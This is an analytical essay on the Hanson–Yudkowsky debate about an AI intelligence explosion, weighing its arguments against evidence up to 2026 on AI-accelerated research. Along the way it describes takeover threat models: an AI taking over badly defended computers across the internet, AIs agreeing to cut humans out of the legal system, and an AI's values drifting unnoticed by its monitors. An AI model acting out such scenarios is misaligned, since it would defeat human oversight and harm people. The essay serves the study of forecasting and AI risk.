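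Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He expected that bringing an AI to a critical point would take some number of years. From there it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology (machines that build things at the scale of molecules), and by more after that. Two to six orders of magnitude is 7 to 20 doublings, far fewer than Hanson had assumed.

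On 11 December, in "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. He still called the range from a week to a century a narrow window, but wrote that his core argument "does not require one-week speed" and would also work with a two-year takeoff. Two years is about 10¹⁷ operations, in the middle of the range he had predicted a takeoff would miss. His wider case therefore didn't depend on the antiprediction, though it still needed at least one of his reasons for expecting a takeoff to hold.

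### How separate the routes are

Yudkowsky gave no probabilities for his three T-shirt arguments, so suppose that each has a 20 per cent chance of being right and that any one of them would be enough for a hard takeoff. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, which leaves a 49 per cent chance of a hard takeoff. If they are either all right or all wrong, the chance is still 20 per cent. If all three need a further premise that has only a 10 per cent chance of being true, none of them can have a 20 per cent chance, and the total cannot exceed 10 per cent, however many arguments someone adds that need the same premise.

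Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Singularity Institute made similar arguments. Luke Muehlhauser wrote, in a draft of a paper he published with Anna Salamon in 2012, that an intelligence explosion can come about "through many different paths", like the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets. He cited work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman to argue that people tend to underestimate how likely such events are.

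A LessWrong post of November 2011, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, quoted this passage and objected to it with an example. Mary may go to the supermarket because she is hungry, thirsty or in need of a coffee machine. Any of these reasons would be enough, so the trip looks likely. But she also needs money, the shop has to be open, and the example doesn't specify whether Mary is a human or a dog. The post argued that the case for danger from AI has similar requirements hidden in phrases such as "explosive recursive self-improvement".

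One reader replied that the choice was a false one, because anyone can write the same claim either as a list of alternatives or as a list of requirements. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whom the post also quoted, had already said in June 2011 that any prediction can be made to sound like a long string of requirements. Another reader spent ten minutes listing the requirements for danger from AI, found four, and rated three of them at least 98 per cent likely. So the supermarket example shows that shared requirements can matter, but one still has to find them and estimate how likely they are.

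*Hard Takeoff* suggests that Yudkowsky's hardware route partly depends on his feedback route. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that improves itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind would take fifty years. It then takes over badly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, fifty years would become five. Every later improvement would also run on the larger system and so be more likely to lead to others, which Yudkowsky compared to adding uranium to a pile until it goes critical. The extra hardware in this example causes a takeoff by strengthening the feedback. He also thought that hardware would do little for a stupid program, and he would not have feared Cyc, a large collection of hand-entered common-sense facts, on a computer the size of the Moon.

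The comparison with chimpanzees is more independent. Yudkowsky suggested that general intelligence might be like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". If so, human programmers could add the last gear themselves, and the AI would leap ahead without improving itself. But he called this only a light suggestion, because humans and chimpanzees have had time to adapt a good deal since they separated.

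### Diminishing returns near human ability

All three routes depend on improvements continuing to add substantial ability around and beyond the human level. If each gain in design, hardware or research added much less ability than the last, feedback would weaken, the slope would flatten and a thousand times the hardware would add little.

In the comments on "What Core Argument?", Yudkowsky allowed that minds might eventually reach diminishing returns, but said they do not on the way up to human intelligence. He expected the same to hold for some distance beyond, because nothing is special about the human level and human minds have many visible flaws. Hanson could not see why visible flaws ruled out diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replied that correcting the flaws would be enough to go past human ability. Scientists spend so little of their thinking on key insights, and so much on red herrings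 and silly ideas, that he saw room for at least a thousandfold speed-up. Hanson replied that he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. One can know that a better design exists without knowing how much work it would take to find, so a list of flaws was not enough to support this part of Yudkowsky's argument.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not supported their assumptions about growth. They claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad thought such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, though he did not call it impossible. Fast growth often ends. For example, a well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now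 expects it to level off at about 11 billion. Thorstad also criticised the philosopher David Chalmers for inferring a lasting trend from Alan Turing's early success in designing computers, because a single point on a curve cannot show what happens further along. The same objection applies to extrapolating from a steep rise in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans.

Thorstad's main evidence was that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law held only because companies greatly increased their research. This bears directly on Yudkowsky's question about computers doing the research, but it weakens his argument less than it seems to. Chips doubled about 21 times in that period,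 so each doubling required only about 14 per cent more research than the last. If the researchers ran on the chips, each doubling would supply twice as much research. Growth would still speed up, as long as thinking was the only thing limiting progress.

Often it is not, and Thorstad had a stronger objection here. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, which are unlikely to become thousands of times more efficient overnight. If an AI can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Such bottlenecks would weaken the one-week forecast more than a forecast of a two-year takeoff.

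Thorstad also argued that ability grows much more slowly than computing power. He cited a survey in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The ratings are weak evidence, because a fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed amount. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky had argued that IBM's Deep Blue needed exponentially more search for each step up because it searched the raw tree of moves, whereas people seem to improve steadily with study because they learn the game's regularities. He guessed that an AI somewhere between Deep Blue and a human would get a tenfold speed-up from ten thousand times the computing power.

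### A takeoff inside one project

Hanson's estimate of less than 1 per cent was for a single AI suddenly taking over the world, and every route to that event also requires the takeoff to stay inside one project. Hanson called this premise, locality, "the real sticking point" in "Wrapping Up", on 7 December. He thought AI would progress mostly by accumulating content, which developers can share or sell, and less through insights into a system's basic architecture. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it only about a millionfold, which he considered nowhere near enough. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 49 per cent chance, and gives such a takeoff a 10 per cent chance of staying inside one project, would put the chance of both at about 5 per cent.

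Yudkowsky's fear did not depend entirely on one AI racing ahead of the others. He replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs will keep pace with one another than that people will keep pace with AIs as a group. AIs that did not care about humans could agree to cut humans out of the legal system. Hanson thought the AIs would hesitate to damage the institutions that kept the peace among them.

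Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, still put the chance of this kind of scenario at much less than 1 per cent, because it "stacks up too many unlikely assumptions". The technology must advance in large jumps, improve abilities broadly and stay secret within one project for a long time. The AI must also become an agent, its values must change radically as it grows, and owners who test and monitor it heavily must fail to notice. If these six conditions are independent and each has a 46 per cent chance, the chance of all six is only about 1 per cent. But they may not be independent. For instance, a project that makes one huge advance has less time for its secret to leak. Ignoring such dependence can make Hanson's estimate too low, just as it can make a takeoff look too likely when Yudkowsky lists the possible routes to it.

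Later writers on the risk of AI catastrophe have disagreed in the same way. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2021 treated such a catastrophe as requiring six conditions, with Nate Soares, who in 2022 argued that any one of several conditions could cause it.

### From possible to inevitable

The commenter who accused Yudkowsky of treating a possible foom as inevitable also objected to how he answered some other critics. They were saying that progress up to the first genius-level AI might happen on a human timescale, and Yudkowsky kept replying that progress must eventually become much faster than that, though both claims can be true. The next day, in his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky himself allowed some years before the critical point. The remaining dispute was over how much warning those years would give, which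 counting powers of ten does not help to settle.

Speed also affected the terms of Yudkowsky's bet with Unknown over whether the world would survive a superintelligent AI built without attention to friendliness. Another commenter asked how long the world would have to last. Unknown suggested a week, since Yudkowsky seemed to think that was long enough for an AI to take over, and said the AI would have to be clearly more intelligent than any human. Yudkowsky did not dispute these terms. Under them, Unknown could win after the first week of a takeoff that destroyed the world two years later. LessWrong's *Bets registry* lists the bet as one to be "decided eventually".

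## Which past cases count, and what AI progress has shown since

Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued from history, because counting powers of ten could not settle how a takeoff would go. Hanson compared the arrival of AI to those of humans, farming and industry, because each of these had suddenly sped up growth. In a post of 20 November 2008, later included in their debate book, Yudkowsky objected that calling all four events "singularities" already assumed most of what Hanson wanted to prove. Hanson answered that his concepts came from research on economic growth and that his cases were not an arbitrary list.

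Yudkowsky illustrated the alternative with the death of Socrates. Someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because they know what the poison does where nerves meet muscles, even without having seen anyone drink it. The second method also works for unprecedented things, provided they consist of familiar parts. No earlier event had resembled the beginning of life, but the atoms involved behaved as atoms always had.

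The origin of life was also the only event Yudkowsky would compare to self-improving AI in 2008. He meant the comparison to show how large the change would be and did not try to extrapolate from it, but it does suggest a different answer on locality. In "The First World Takeover", he described how one molecule began to copy itself with errors, which started a search for better designs in a world where no other search was under way. Everything alive descends from that molecule. When it first appeared, there were no other replicators with which it could share improvements.

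Hanson accepted this history, but Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have foreseen it. An observer who knew only the lifeless universe might have expected the replicator to stop spreading at the walls of its tidal pool. Yudkowsky's preferred case therefore shows that unprecedented events happen, but not that causal reasoning can predict them.

### Reference class tennis

In 2010 a LessWrong contributor called taw proposed another class: beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. By taw's count, none of these had ever come true, so people should dismiss the intelligence explosion too. Yudkowsky replied in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), where he called such exchanges "reference class tennis". If he had to play, he would put AI in a class with the origin of life and the change from evolution's designs to human ones. In that class, anyone who expects things to continue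 much as before will look far too cautious. But he saw that, whatever happened, someone could claim afterwards that their class had fit. They could compare a local takeoff to the origin of life, a worldwide speed-up to the invention of farming, or no change at all to a failed prophecy.

Yudkowsky then asked what the research on planning had shown. He imagined records of more than 150 homework assignments, nearly all finished much closer to the deadline than the students had predicted. A new student's assignment resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble one another, so a forecaster can use the usual result and ignore the student's reasons for optimism. Hanson's growth series has only a few entries, and they differ greatly. Yudkowsky found the series interesting, but he could not see how the homework records justified Hanson's warning against adjusting its forecast based on other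 arguments.

Hanson objected that he had never relied on that one projection, and that he had put more effort than most people into engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments, including long after the June 2008 post. He also thought that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. He wanted Yudkowsky to say what "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, why those omissions were reasonable, and how well other people had done using these concepts. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually try to end discussion, but maintained that he had done so in the June post.

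They also argued about contact with aliens. Hanson thought the obvious comparison was with earlier cases of contact. Yudkowsky replied that one could just as easily plot how contacts became more peaceful as technology advanced, and so predict extremely peaceful aliens. He suspected that people reason their way to a conclusion and then look for a reference class that supports it. The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies equally to his own pair of cases, which he chose because he already thought AI would change how designs come about.

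In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky challenged the outside view with the Lucas critique, an argument the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some governments hoped to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But people came to expect the higher inflation and adjusted their wages and prices to it, and the old relationship broke down. Lucas argued that a pattern in past data can depend on how people behave under existing conditions, so a forecaster cannot assume that it will survive a change in those conditions. Yudkowsky thought the growth record had a similar weakness, because human brains had done all the inventing.

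Lucas's critique is strongest against someone who extends a single trend, such as Moore's law. Hanson's series already included several changes in how growth worked, and he was extrapolating from those changes. Economists who accept Lucas's argument still test their causal models against data, as Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to do.

The history of computer chips is a partial test of causal reasoning against trend extrapolation. Processor clock speeds rose for decades and then stalled in about 2004, because smaller transistors leaked too much current and produced too much heat. Robert Dennard and colleagues had pointed out in 1974 that one kind of leakage would not shrink along with the transistor. The chip industry's 2001 roadmap warned that progress could stall as early as 2003. Yet the roadmaps kept projecting rapid increases in clock speed until 2007, although these figures were presented as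 targets. Engineers had identified the cause well in advance, but they could not tell from it whether somebody would find a way round the problem.

A forecaster can also use several reference classes and weight them by relevance. Suppose that a takeoff inside one project has a 50 per cent chance if AI resembles the origin of life, and almost none if it resembles farming or a failed prophecy. Someone who gives the origin-of-life comparison 20 per cent of the weight gets a 10 per cent chance. A forecaster who stays below 1 per cent, as Hanson did, must give that comparison less than 2 per cent of the weight. Choosing the weights requires causal judgment, as does choosing a single class.

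### What Yudkowsky allowed and ruled out

Hanson had already written, on 4 December 2008, that the most important judgment for him was how hard it would be to share information. He expected growth to jump worldwide unless the barriers to sharing were more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than those in the farming and industrial eras. Other countries could copy Britain's inventions in the industrial era, as chimpanzees never could with human inventions. So the choice between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's reference classes depended partly on how easily one AI, or its developers, could use another AI's improvements.

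Yudkowsky had discussed this the day before in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", where he listed three courses that AI might take and three that it should not. Later readers can check this list, unlike his three T-shirt slogans.

| Course of events | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Record by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that its makers only partly understand improves itself to the level of a very smart human, then explodes | Possible, and the main nightmare | Has not happened |
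| Programmers push an AI smoothly up to average human ability | Possible but less likely | Close to what happened |
| Programmers with deep insight build an AI that changes itself only in ways they can prove safe | Possible, and the only way he saw to a friendly AI | Has not happened |
| An AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human, then stops | Should not happen | Has not happened |
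| Programmers push an AI smoothly to somewhat above human level, and it still does not explode | Should not happen | Undecided |
| Many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and improve together as an economy | Should not happen | General models dominate, but developers share a great deal |

He wrote that the second course would count "against me to some degree", but only if the AI was already using huge amounts of hardware or was bad at using more. Otherwise, somebody could set off a takeoff by adding a hundred times as much hardware. Developers did train their models on enormous numbers of chips, which fits the first of these conditions.

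Yudkowsky warned that the last course, his guess at what Hanson expected, might be a "straw misrepresentation". He thought an AI could do biology research like a human only if it had a general mind that could also learn many other jobs. He compared an AI with only one such ability to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He did well on this point. Developers now use one model for programming, mathematics, translation and much else, rather than building a separate AI for each profession.

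Yudkowsky's prediction about trade in AI improvements has held up badly. In 2008 AI researchers used many incompatible designs, and a developer could not buy ready-made knowledge to plug into a new program. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs with the same code would form their own concepts after seeing an apple, so their thoughts would be "written in a different language". He therefore expected improvements to tend to stay inside the AI that made them. He said that anyone who expected this to change should make the case for it.

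Hanson expected AI designs to converge. He argued that new technologies usually begin in many styles and then settle on one, as cars did after early experiments with steam. AI developers have since converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer. They routinely adapt a network trained for one purpose to another, and an improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text. On this question, Hanson's pattern from older technologies gave a better forecast than Yudkowsky's reasoning about minds, which relied heavily on the state of AI in 2008.

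### Scoring the debate

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a post on LessWrong, compared the two men's predictions more systematically. To avoid picking convenient quotations, the reviewer used only the debate book, and considered only questions on which strong evidence had since appeared. For each one, the reviewer asked whether a follower of Yudkowsky or a follower of Hanson would have been more surprised by what happened.

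Yudkowsky was closer to right about Cyc, the hand-built collection of facts, which he had called mostly bogus and Hanson had thought promising. He was also closer, though by less, on whether AI would arrive before brain emulation. Hanson was closer on sharing knowledge between AIs and on whether one project's improvements would help others. He was also closer on how much computing power mattered. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and he expected better algorithms to matter far more than hardware. But from 2012 on, developers made most of their progress by training much larger networks on much more hardware.

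Some results were harder to interpret. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that AI could do without accumulated human knowledge, which Hanson considered essential. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to progress quickly. Language models have since become far more general than AlphaGo Zero by learning from a large share of all human writing, which fits Hanson's view better.

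The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, though readers could reasonably judge the two about equal or put Hanson well ahead, depending on how they weighted the topics. The reviewer also thought Hanson's preference for tested concepts had held up well, which is true of sharing but less so of other topics. Hanson expected emulation to come first because he relied on trend projections and on the opinion of most older AI researchers that programming an AI directly would take many decades.

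Yudkowsky thought that later events supported his view. In a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he argued that Hanson would not have expected a model as general as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He thought GPT-3 was even further from Hanson's position than his own prediction had been, because it was simpler in design and more general than Yudkowsky had expected. The reviewer searched the book for a clear prediction that simple designs would generalise so well and did not find one, although Yudkowsky had plainly expected a human-level AI to be general.

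One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared such predictions to astrology, because people could still argue about how they had turned out. Another thought the reviewer had misread the evidence on several points. The score covers several premises behind a local takeoff, but it has limited bearing on the main dispute, because nothing that had happened by 2023 could show how fast AI would improve once it did most of the research itself.

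### Smooth progress, so far

AI has improved over years under the direction of human researchers, and several companies have kept pace with one another. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have general models among the most capable. Nobody has seen a project go from negligible to overwhelming power in a week. This counts against a sudden local takeoff at the levels of ability AI has already passed, but not against one that starts at a higher level.

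The evaluation nonprofit METR measures AI progress by how long the tasks that models can complete would take a human. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this task length doubled every four months in METR's original results. That is eightfold growth in a year, which is very fast for a technology but slow enough for people to follow. This pace falls within the range of timescales that Yudkowsky had expected an AI to miss.

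Yudkowsky had ruled out AI going smoothly past the human level, and it is harder to decide whether he was right about this. Models do better than most people at programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. They do worse where success depends on judgment. For METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But most people could not design a useful AI evaluation either. AI has passed average human ability in many fields but remains below good researchers in some of the skills that research needs.

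Yudkowsky also allowed that growth could look exponential over a short enough period, because developers move their money to whatever is holding them back. A few years of smooth progress beyond the human level would therefore be some evidence against his view but would not clearly refute it.

### Computers doing the research

In his first slogan, Yudkowsky asked what happens when computers do the research, and there is now some direct evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR spent 11 weeks on the study, examined data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). It tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about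 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

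Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' labour, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models get better partly through more training compute and partly through better algorithms. If the extra speed comes only from algorithms, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of labour, and AI must multiply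 labour by four to nine. She raises her rough estimate to ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve.

Cotra describes this as though each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Yudkowsky's scenario of chip researchers running on their own chips is very similar, but in it progress would also become ten times as fast. Cotra estimates that progress only about doubles, because experiments and training runs do not speed up with the researchers. The feedback Yudkowsky described exists, but the bottlenecks Thorstad stressed have greatly weakened it.

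One doubling also doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. If the pace doubled once and then held steady, the result would resemble one of Hanson's faster growth modes, though within AI research rather than the whole economy. Yudkowsky's view requires the pace to keep rising as AI models improve. Cotra thinks this could happen, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

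The cause of the speed-up is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46 per cent, and doubling compute alone speeds it up by 37 per cent. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit, since on this account AI's help was also the reason to buy the extra chips. But the distinction matters for a takeoff, because an AI in a basement could not buy chips on Anthropic's scale.

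METR's finding supports the first slogan but is weak evidence about locality. The higher figure for Anthropic alone might mean that the company is pulling away from its rivals, or only that METR had seen Anthropic's unreleased models and not theirs. Anthropic said that its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes that other companies could use its discoveries, as Hanson predicted in 2008. It is also trying to keep those discoveries to itself, and a local takeoff would depend partly on how long a company can do that.
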